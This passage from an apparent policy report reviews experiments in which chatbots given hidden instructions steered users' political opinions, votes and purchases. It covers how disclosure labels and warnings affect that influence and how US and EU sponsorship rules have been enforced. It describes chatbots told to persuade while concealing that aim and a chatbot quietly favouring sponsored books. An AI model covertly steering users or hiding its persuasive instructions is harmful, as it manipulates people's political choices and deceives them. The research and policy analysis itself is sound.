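*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment much closer to covert steering. The researchers told 299 Democrats and Republicans only that they would be using AI language models to complete some tasks. Hidden text added to each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

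In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most treated it like a search engine. Participants asked what the subject was in about four-fifths of their opening questions, and only about 6% of them wanted the model's opinion. Both Democrats and Republicans became less favourable to liberal proposals after talking to the conservative model than after talking to the neutral one. The liberal model didn't increase support for those proposals more than the neutral one did, because the neutral model had already moved both parties in the liberal direction.

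In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the model and then made a final one. Democrats who got the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who got the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5 points more.

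Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested a subtler form of steering. Their three chatbots used the same accurate facts about American defence spending. One had hidden instructions to argue for less spending, another had hidden instructions to argue for more, and the third was neutral. Both steered chatbots were instructed to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. On an eight-point scale, support for defence spending rose by 0.18 after the pro-spending chatbot, fell by 0.44 after the anti-spending one and fell by 0.25 after the neutral one. Only the pro-spending chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral one's. The results cover 336 people; more than a third of those recruited didn't finish.

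Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people hardened their views when a chatbot argued against their values, but their figures make this doubtful. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the anti-spending chatbot, 12 wanted more spending afterward, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

The best test of covert steering so far comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, participants usually had three minutes to discuss the proposal with a chatbot. Some chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others had only been told to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants could not tell from the screen which kind they had. The hidden instruction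 moved answers towards the chatbot's side by 10.6 percentage points compared with the other chatbots. Across all the conversations, the effect was strongest on taxes.

The uninstructed chatbots had no detectable effect, although the researchers had chosen the most liberal and most conservative models they could find on each subject. This suggests that deliberate instructions change opinions far more than unintended slant does, which matters for deciding what to regulate.

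An earlier experiment found that unintended slant can shift voters' preferences. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with one of three ordinary models, while another 240 wrote down their political thoughts without using a chatbot. Nobody had told the models to persuade, but they favoured Biden, and his lead among the voters who talked to them grew from 0.7% to 4.6%.

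That headline figure makes the effect look larger than it was. Average support for Biden rose only from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the models added between 1.5 and 2.3 points compared with the control group. The lead grew faster than average support because 24% of undecided people moved to Biden, which took only a small change in their views.

The two findings may be compatible. A question that allows only "support" or "oppose" can easily miss a shift of a point or two. Aldahoul and colleagues also ruled out only effects above a threshold they had set in advance. Potter and colleagues could not tell which feature of the conversations had moved people, because their control group had no conversation.

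A slanted AI answer can also shift opinions without a conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, some of which included an AI summary that took a side on a public issue. Readers' opinions and support for related policies moved towards the summary's position, and their opinions moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. Many people now see AI summaries whenever they use a search engine, even if they didn't mean to consult an AI.

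### Whether people noticed

Few of these studies report whether participants noticed the slant. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of those who had used a biased model said it was probably or definitely biased, which is little better than guessing. The slant wasn't especially subtle. On a standard political questionnaire, the liberal model took a side on every question and the conservative one on 94%.

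Participants who noticed the bias shifted their opinions about as much as those who didn't, although Fisher and colleagues accept that their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI resisted the bias slightly better in some comparisons. In the book-buying experiment described earlier, even fewer people noticed that the chatbot favoured sponsored titles.

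People are also poor at spotting false claims. In the 2026 contest between models and human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

An obvious slant can still put people off. Some of the Trump supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment complained that the model was left-wing and came away liking Biden less. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, raised Trump supporters' leaning towards Biden by 0.8 points, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, raised it by 3.3. One man whose support for Trump fell from 100% to 60% called his chat the best conversation about politics he had ever had. An owner who wants to win over opponents therefore has good reason to steer discreetly.

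### Compared with political advertising

Political advertisements have small effects. Vargiu and Nai give less than one percentage point of the vote as a realistic figure. Aldahoul and colleagues cite two large sets of advertising experiments. In one, the average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the other, the average effect was 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 2.3 points in less prominent races in 2018.

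Steered chatbots appear to shift opinions more than candidate advertisements do, although the studies use different scales. The advertising effect of 0.049 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots shifted opinions of presidential candidates by two or three points, roughly twice as much. Other experiments found ten-point shifts, but these were on policy issues, so candidate advertisements are a poor comparison.

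People also spend more time with chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares videos of 30 to 60 seconds with chatbot conversations that could last up to 500 seconds. Length and speed seem to account for much of the chatbots' advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their 2026 models to a human debater's pace and message length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

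A comparison of average effects leaves out competition. Rival campaigns each buy advertisements, so some of their influence cancels out. An owner who steers a popular assistant pushes all its users in the same direction, with no rival to counter it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, because they can decide which positions their models promote.

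### From paid surveys to daily use

These experiments probably overstate the effect of a single real conversation, because they took place in online surveys whose participants had agreed to pay attention. Wise and colleagues required at least six messages, and Aldahoul and colleagues kept people in front of the chatbot for three minutes. In 391 of the conversations, participants waited out the three minutes without typing anything. The British participants in the 2025 project were more willing, averaging seven exchanges even though they could leave after two and keep their fee.

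Outside a survey, someone may ask one question, skim the answer and close the app. They will also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns before they vote. Both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that many people would choose to have the long, fact-filled political discussions that worked best. A field experiment could settle how much chatbots change opinions in everyday use, but Potter and colleagues point out that influencing real voters this way would raise ethical problems.

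Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations could renew a small shift in opinion before it fades, or add to it. Survey participants usually discuss an issue with the chatbot once, whereas people return to their own assistant for recipes, work and medical questions, and may come to trust it. But regular use would also give people more chances to notice a slant, and later conversations might add little to the first. None of these experiments tested months of ordinary use, and the studies that hid the steering did not check whether its effects lasted.

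### How many votes could change

Erikson reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot voting advice for the October 2025 parliamentary election. In the British figures given earlier, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it. The American figures are higher, at up to 40%, but they cover any use of AI for election information.

A chatbot's voting advice can be useful even when it is slanted. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 Germans and asked which party each should choose. For most of them, following the advice would have brought their vote closer to their own views, and people with little formal education or interest in politics stood to gain most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard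 matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties with left-wing economic policies. A user who received one plausible recommendation could not see this pattern.

A hypothetical election gives a sense of scale. Suppose that 10 million people vote, that 5% of them ask a chatbot how to vote, and that a net 2% of those switch to the side it favours:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10,000 votes

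The 10,000 switched votes are 0.1% of the total. In a two-candidate race, each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 20,000. The 5% comes from the British figure, but the 2% is an assumption. Lin and colleagues measured a shift of two or three points on a scale of preference, and most people who move that far will still vote the same way.

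The total changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below alters one of them and keeps the rest.

| Hypothetical | Votes switched | Share of all votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| One voter in seven asks a chatbot | About 28,600 | 0.29% |
| Only one assistant, with a quarter of those users, is steered | 2,500 | 0.025% |
| A net 10% switch, on an unfamiliar ballot measure | 50,000 | 0.5% |
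| Only a seventh of the effect survives until polling day | About 1,400 | 0.014% |

Only a few elections are close enough for 10,000 votes in 10 million to decide them. Audience size matters as much as persuasive strength, so the owner of a popular assistant could affect a result, but a shop with a steered help-desk chatbot could not.

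## Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Requiring a notice could make a steered chatbot less persuasive without banning it. Most disclosure rules assume that people resist once they know somebody is trying to persuade them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described this idea in 1994 as the persuasion knowledge model. Over a lifetime, people learn how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to persuade them. When they recognize an attempt, they can ask what the persuader wants and look for weak points in the argument. If they take the message for neutral information, they have no reason to do either.

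*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 57 sets of data on notices attached to product placements, advertorials, blog posts and similar material. On average, the notices increased resistance and lowered people's opinion of the brand and of whoever carried the message. But recognizing a post as advertising only helped people remember the brand; their opinion of it changed when they understood that somebody was trying to influence them. So a line naming the business federation may do little for the resident in the tax example unless she works out from it that the federation wants to change her mind.

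*Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that few people noticed advertising disclosures, although those who did became more alert to persuasion. In 2018 Facebook began stating in its political advertisements who had paid for them. Binford tracked Facebook users' eye movements in an experiment with 120 people and found that they looked at the new line but were no better at identifying the sponsor. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, many viewers missed an AI disclaimer in small type, while larger type reduced their trust in the advertisement.

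### Labelling the AI or showing its instructions

The most direct test of notices on political chatbots took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU began to require AI-identity labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They took the policies and the chatbot's instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiment, choosing policies on which participants' views had shifted a lot. The instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep the goal of persuading secret.

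All the participants learned that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Only the notices differed:

- One group saw an ordinary chat window with no notice.
- A second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that their conversation partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The third group saw the same card with more on it. It gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that it had orders not to admit it was persuading. Their banner added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

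Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Adding the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

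The label failed even though almost 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that it told people nothing new, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the group with no label falsely remembered seeing one.

That is probably only part of the explanation, because AI labels can fail even when they tell people something they didn't know. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. A label crediting an "expert AI model" changed most people's beliefs about the author, but the messages moved opinions just as far. The word "expert" may have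 made the AI seem more authoritative, so a plainer label might have reduced the effect slightly.

Labels make AI-generated pictures less persuasive. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling a post reduced belief in the claims its image implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. A photograph persuades partly because it seems to record something that happened, and it loses that force when viewers learn that a machine made it. Learning who or what wrote an argument, such as one that employers will leave the state, doesn't change how strong the argument is.

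Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reacted much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were hardly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice, but thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties for it. A sponsor that complies with a disclosure rule could lose half the persuasive effect and some of its reputation, which gives it a strong incentive to evade the rule.

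### What this implies for the EU's advertising rules

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that lawmakers would do better to follow the reasoning of the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising than to rely on AI labels. The regulation's labels reveal a political purpose, whereas an AI label only describes the technology.

Their experiment supports the broad idea that a notice should reveal a purpose, but it did not test the notice that the regulation requires. No group saw a sponsor's name, and the third group saw the chatbot's instructions, which the regulation doesn't make anyone publish. Even the people without a notice knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and their support still rose by 12.6 points. Every group heard about a campaign, so the effect of mentioning one is unknown.

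The experiment also can't show which part of the card worked. The order to hide the chatbot's aim may have alarmed people more than the aim itself. If so, a sponsor could make the notice less alarming by leaving that order out of the system prompt. A sponsor could also describe its purpose misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want any such disclosure to be binding and open to audit.

The book-buying experiment described earlier is the closest thing to a test of a sponsor label inside a chatbot conversation. Salvi and colleagues found no significant benefit from a "Sponsored" tag and an advance warning. Each group had about 400 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points, so the experiment may have missed a smaller benefit. But even with the labels on the screen, participants scored only 35% on a measure of whether they could identify the books the chatbot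 had pushed.

This may be because a tag on the sponsored book doesn't reveal how the chatbot plays down the other books. In the transcripts, people were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats about the others or described them flatly. Sometimes the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### A general warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a large reduction with much less information in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They gave people a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. They did not say that the chatbot people were about to use was doing any of this.

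Across two experiments, warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, and the general warning alone cut it by 46%. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some warnings also named the side the chatbot had been instructed to argue. There, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points out of 100 and the one that named the side reduced it by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

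The 48% figure depends on the averaging method. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the effect by 2.1 points, compared with an average change of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning. That is a reduction of about a quarter, and the two figures presumably differ because the methods weight topics differently. The evidence that warnings reduce the effect is stronger than the evidence that they halve it.

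If telling users which way an assistant has been steered adds nothing, there is less reason to require disclosure case by case. A legislature could require the same warning on every chatbot, and regulators wouldn't have to find out who had instructed which one. The warning would also appear on assistants steered by their owners and assistants repeating planted web pages, which a sponsor notice wouldn't cover. It also wouldn't depend on the honesty of the people doing the steering.

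But the comparison between the two warnings rests on a single experiment. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that naming the direction could have weakened or strengthened the warning by up to three points, about the size of the general warning's entire effect. The setting probably also helped the general warning, because people read it just before a chatbot argued with them, usually against their own view, and could guess that it applied. A resident who sees the same warning above every recipe and holiday plan has less reason to connect it with an answer about income tax.

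A general warning also does not identify anyone to hold responsible. People in the British experiment turned against the campaign only when they saw what it had told the chatbot to do. A journalist or a rival campaign can follow up on a notice that names the State Business Federation, but not on a warning that any chatbot might be biased.

### Where warnings did little

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, also tried a general notice, which made no detectable difference. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a US citizen. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of such a belief in three rounds, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

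The general notice said that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. DiGiuseppe and Robison estimated its effect at 0.017 standard deviations, practically zero. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about political donations or statements by OpenAI's Sam Altman and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. These warnings reduced the change in people's beliefs by 23% without the material on Altman and by 28% with it.

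The wording may explain why this general notice failed when Orchinik and Rand's succeeded. Theirs raised the possibility that a chatbot had a motive and selected its evidence accordingly. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as a flaw companies were trying to fix, which gives people less reason to suspect that anyone wants to persuade them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

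A later experiment by some of the same researchers tested whether warnings help. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, participants answered questions on subjects such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool suggested answers favouring one side. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position even if they used none of its text. The researchers told some participants beforehand or afterwards that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the team. Autocomplete presents no open argument, so people may not know what to resist even after a warning. In this respect, a chatbot that quietly leaves out a source is more like autocomplete than like a campaigner, but none of these experiments tested whether a notice counters steering by omission.

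| What the notice told people | Who tested it | Change in influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI is talking or wrote the message | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr; Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| The AI may be biased despite efforts at balance | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| The autocomplete tool is biased | Naaman and colleagues, as reported by Scientific American | None detected |
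| The chatbot promotes some products, and these are the sponsored ones | Salvi and colleagues | 61.2% to 55.5%, not statistically significant |
| The chatbot's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 23% to 28% |
| AI can be prompted to persuade and may be selective | Orchinik and Rand | Down 46% |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion, quoted on the card | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |

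The percentages come from different tasks and are only roughly comparable. Still, the notices that clearly worked disclosed a motive or a political side. The book experiment is an exception, since its participants knew the chatbot would promote certain products. They may have had less reason to resist, because choosing a sponsored novel does little harm if the novel is good.

### A sponsor's name, a familiar assistant and repeated use

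None of these chatbot experiments tested a sponsor's name by itself, although most existing disclosure laws focus on naming the sponsor. The closest evidence comes from adding Altman's name, photograph and political ties to the warning about training data, which increased the warning's effect only from 23% to 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Altman was not paying for a message about any of the topics, and the researchers had also reworded the rest of the warning.

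Naming the sponsor should help most when users can guess what the sponsor wants. Users can guess what a business federation thinks of a tax rise, but not what "Citizens for a Better State" thinks of it. Under the model rule set out earlier, the notice would say that the federation "paid to influence this assistant's answers about the income tax vote". That wording discloses the attempt to persuade as well as the sponsor's name, so it is more likely to weaken the effect than a bare "paid for by" line.

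It is also unclear how well a notice would work on an assistant that people already use and trust. The closest evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT and were still affected by the stronger warnings. The British participants used an unfamiliar campaign chatbot, which may be easier to distrust than a program that has already helped them. But a notice that a familiar assistant is serving someone else's interests would be more surprising, and disclosure tends to have more effect when it tells people something they didn't know.

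Repetition could matter more than either. In these chatbot experiments, every warning came at the start of a single session, and in the British experiment people couldn't skip the card for ten seconds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that the effect may weaken as users get used to the notice. Timing may also matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that detect manipulative chatbots, cites brain-scan research in which people ignored warnings more often when the warnings interrupted a task than when they came at a quieter moment. A notice beside each answer appears while the user is trying to read that answer.

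A simple calculation shows how much this could reduce the benefit. Suppose a notice halves the effect on people who read it, and a third of users read it:

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The total effect then falls by a sixth. In the hypothetical election in which a steered assistant switched 10,000 votes, it would still switch about 8,300. The one-third figure is an assumption, but no law can make people read a notice as carefully as participants in a paid survey do.

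### The cost to accurate answers

The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study also had a serious drawback. The chatbot's claims were correct in the view of most economists, so making it less persuasive left more people with mistaken beliefs. Among participants who had held their misconception strongly, 34.4% abandoned it without a warning, compared with only 22.1% after the warning that included Altman. People who read that warning argued back more, trusted chatbots slightly less afterwards, and were less willing to let one challenge their views again.

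Everything the researchers said about Altman was true. They told Republicans about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. A campaign that dislikes an assistant's accurate answer about its tax plan could use the same method, picking real facts about the company behind the assistant to make supporters doubt the answer. Required notices could supply some of those facts, particularly if they disclosed a trivial payment as prominently as a large one.

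Orchinik and Rand found less unintended harm. Their warnings lowered trust in generative AI by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points out of 100. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject a particular true claim, and the researchers left the effect on beneficial persuasion to later work. Studies of misinformation have mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which teaching people about manipulation made them better at telling reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which learning about emotional manipulation helped people spot it, but helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

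In the tax example, the steered chatbot's estimate of $400 million a year in revenue is sound, but the resident has reason to doubt its claim about employers leaving. A notice that this chatbot has instructions to stress the costs to employers would help her tell the two apart, while a general warning that chatbots may be biased would not. Specific notices may therefore be worthwhile even if they reduce persuasion no more than general ones. If only one political conversation in 100 involved steering, a warning on every chatbot would make people more sceptical in all 100, including the 99 in which nobody had tampered with the answer.

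## How disclosure rules have been enforced

A sponsor that hides its role avoids whatever effect a notice would have had, so a disclosure law works only if the sponsor or its partner risks being caught and penalized. American broadcasting has the longest record of how often that happens.

### Payola

In the 1950s, record companies paid disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives that had been investigating rigged television quiz shows held hearings on payola in early 1960, where disc jockeys testified about the money they had taken.

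Stations already had to announce payments they received, but much of the money had gone directly to presenters. In September 1960 Congress made it a crime to give or take such a payment without telling the station, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The new offence didn't apply to earlier payments, so Alan Freed, the best-known disc jockey of the period, instead pleaded guilty to commercial bribery under New York law in December 1962 and was fined $300. He had lost his radio job three years earlier, which probably hurt him more than the fine.

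### The Education Department's commentator

According to PR Watch's *Time To Pay for Payola Pundit Armstrong Williams*, Williams, a conservative television commentator, had a $240,000 contract with the US Education Department to promote No Child Left Behind, President George W. Bush's education law. During 2004 he discussed the law on programmes that didn't mention the contract. USA Today revealed it in January 2005, using documents obtained under freedom of information law.

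Several thousand people complained to the FCC. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007), the agency then demanded documents from Williams's company and from Ketchum, the public relations firm that had hired it on the department's behalf. The two firms supplied evidence including more than 100 hours of recordings. FCC staff identified the episodes in which Williams discussed the law without a sponsor announcement, then questioned the stations' owners.

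In October 2007, more than three and a half years after the first broadcasts, the FCC proposed fining two companies at a standard rate of $4,000 per broadcast. Sonshine Family Television faced a $40,000 fine because its Pennsylvania station had aired episodes of Williams's show ten times. Sinclair Broadcast Group faced a $36,000 fine because nine of its stations had each shown an election programme with Williams as a guest.

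Sonshine suggested that the $100 it had received for each broadcast was too little to count, but the FCC replied that any payment of money counts. The FCC later reduced Sonshine's fine by $8,000, as Next TV's *No Fine Left Behind* reports. Sinclair said it would refuse to pay and would go to court, according to Next TV's *FCC Fines Stations Over Armstrong*. The FCC was most lenient with Williams's company, which had the valuable contract. The company held no broadcasting licence, and the FCC only warned it that it would be fined for a repeat violation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007).

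Even the announcements the FCC wanted might not have told viewers about the government's role. Sonshine's $100 came from Williams's company, and the FCC said Sinclair should have announced that Williams furnished the programme. Both station owners said nobody had told them about any payment further up the chain.

### Sinclair's cancer segments

Sinclair faced enforcement again a decade later. In 2016 its stations began airing paid segments about a cancer institute in Utah, either as local news stories or as half-hour programmes. They aired them more than 1,700 times without naming the Huntsman Cancer Foundation as the sponsor, according to the FCC statement quoted in MediaPost's *FCC Hits Sinclair With Record $48 Million Fine, Including Sponsorship ID Violations*. In December 2017 the FCC proposed a fine of more than $13 million, or a little under $8,000 per broadcast, its largest ever for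 hidden sponsorship.

Sinclair settled in May 2020 for $48 million. Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree* attributes $13 million of that to the sponsorship violations. The settlement also closed investigations into a failed merger and into Sinclair's negotiations with companies that carry its channels. Sinclair admitted breaking the sponsorship rules and accepted a four-year compliance plan, according to the FCC's *Commission Adopts Order and Enters into Consent Decree with Sinclair Broadcast Group*. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that Sinclair should not be able to pay its way out (Poynter, 2020).

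### When the named sponsor is a front

In these cases the stations made no announcement. The FCC has done much less when a station names a sponsor but somebody else supplied the money.

In 1980 Californians voted on a proposal to restrict smoking in public places. Tobacco companies funded the campaign against it, and supporters of the proposal complained that broadcasters named only the campaign committee as the sponsor of its advertisements. The FCC declined to act. In *Loveday v. FCC* (1983) a federal appeals court agreed that the law didn't require stations to investigate who was behind a committee.

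Campaign finance groups tried again in 2014 with complaints about television stations that had named a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums, as the sponsor of ads when a single donor had provided most of its money. The donor was listed in public campaign finance records. The FCC's staff dismissed the complaints within a few months, partly because the groups hadn't first given the stations evidence that the named sponsor wasn't the real one.

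A similar limit weakened the FCC's rule on programmes from foreign governments. In 2021, after reports that American stations were carrying Russian and Chinese state programming without disclosing it, the agency told stations to check their airtime customers against two federal lists of foreign agents and media outlets. In *NAB v. FCC* (2022) the court struck down that check because the Communications Act didn't let the FCC make stations search beyond their own employees and the people they deal with. It left the rest of the rule in place. Since 2024 stations have been able to comply by having the customer either certify that it isn't a foreign government body or send proof that it isn't on the lists.

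A law on chatbots could fail in the same way. The business federation in the tax example could pay through "Citizens for a Better State", and a developer that put this name in its notice would have done everything a broadcaster must do. Lawmakers who wanted the notice to name the federation would need to require developers to look for the name behind the committee. They could also make committees name their donors, as San Francisco does.

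### The FEC's missing votes

No party can hold more than three of the FEC's six seats, and the FEC needs four votes to act, so either party can block a case. In 2011 Facebook asked whether its small advertisements had to carry disclaimers. No answer received four votes, and the FEC didn't adopt new rules for internet disclaimers until eleven years later.

The FEC has lacked a quorum for the past 19 months, so it hasn't been able to hold even a tied vote. It had two commissioners during the 2026 midterm elections. In July 2026 a Republican and a Democratic House member brought it a request about artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). But two commissioners cannot issue an advisory opinion or approve an enforcement action.

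Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters are waiting at the Federal Election Commission. About a third are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees, who would give the commission four members, two from each party. Every decision would then have to be unanimous.

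### Washington State and Meta

State regulators can be much tougher. In Washington State, anyone can ask a company that sells political advertisements who paid for them, how much they paid, and whom the advertisements reached. In December 2018 Meta, the owner of Facebook, received a $200,000 penalty for answering two requests incompletely. It soon announced that it would stop taking election advertisements in the state, but they continued to appear. Three members of the public sent further requests in 2019 and 2021, and Meta again left out required information.

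Meta was not concealing every sponsor. Its public Ad Library already held much of what the law required, but it gave prices and audience sizes only as approximations and omitted sponsors' street addresses and how they had paid. The state's Public Disclosure Commission investigated after receiving complaints, and the attorney general sued in April 2020. In 2022 a judge found that Meta had broken the law intentionally. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $10,000 for each violation and tripled it:

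822 × $10,000 × 3 = $24,660,000

Legal costs, which were also tripled, added $10.5 million. In the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 18 June, six of the nine justices upheld the finding that Meta was liable. They split three ways on the fine, so the trial judge's figure stood. The state regulator believes the fine is the largest campaign finance penalty in American history, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026).

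The size of the fine depended heavily on how the court counted violations. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) points out that the 822 violations involved 411 advertisements, each counted twice because more than one request covered it. Three justices would have counted each advertisement once, which would have halved the fine.

In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 13 November, Meta asks the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, arguing that it conflicts with *McManus*, which protected newspapers from a similar Maryland law. Meta says Washington's disclosure duties make it financially irrational to carry political advertisements there and notes that only three people requested the information between 2018 and 2021. In October a judge paused an order requiring full compliance while Meta seeks that review, according to Law360's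 *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*, so the order is still not in effect seven years after the first of those requests.

### Tenet Media

The Justice Department moved faster when the hidden money was Russian. On 4 September 2024, less than a year after the media company Tenet launched, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT of sending Tenet close to $10 million through foreign shell companies. Tenet paid well-known conservative commentators to make videos. One contract offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, according to Hacking But Legal. Tenet posted about 2,000 videos, none of which disclosed a Russian connection.

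Prosecutors had the contracts, bank transfers and private messages. According to the indictment, Tenet's founders told others that the money came from a European financier, who didn't exist, but privately called their investors "the Russians". The charges were brought under the Foreign Agents Registration Act and money laundering law. Prosecutors did not have to show that a video was false or had changed anyone's mind.

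The two defendants are in Russia and will probably never stand trial. Prosecutors didn't charge Tenet, its founders or the commentators, whom the government describes as victims of the deception. Similar prosecutions may now be harder to bring. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal cases under the foreign agents law to conduct resembling traditional espionage, and the FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence.

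Covert domestic political spending seldom leads to an enforcement case. Fang's *Is Your Favorite Influencer's Opinion Bought and Sold* reports that more than 500 social media creators took part in a covert effort by Democratic donors to promote Kamala Harris in 2024. The effort came to light only when documents surfaced. Conservative influencers allegedly received offers of money to oppose limits on buying sugary drinks with food stamps. A reporter exposed that scheme after noticing that several accounts had posted nearly the same words. Fang argues that neither group broke any rule. California does have a disclosure law for influencers, and in May 2026 a state watchdog was investigating an undisclosed $10,000 payment for an interview with Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor, according to The Bulwark's *That Political Video You Just Liked Is Probably an Ad*.

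### Platforms that left

Companies can also respond to a disclosure law by refusing political advertisements, as Meta did in Washington State. In France, Twitter and Google stopped taking some or all political and issue advertisements in 2019, according to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025).

The largest withdrawal from political advertising came as the EU's Regulation 2024/900 took effect. Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU on 22 September 2025, and Meta stopped on 6 October, four days before the regulation applied in full. Meta blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" (Sours 2025, *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics from Running*). TikTok had banned political advertising worldwide in 2019.

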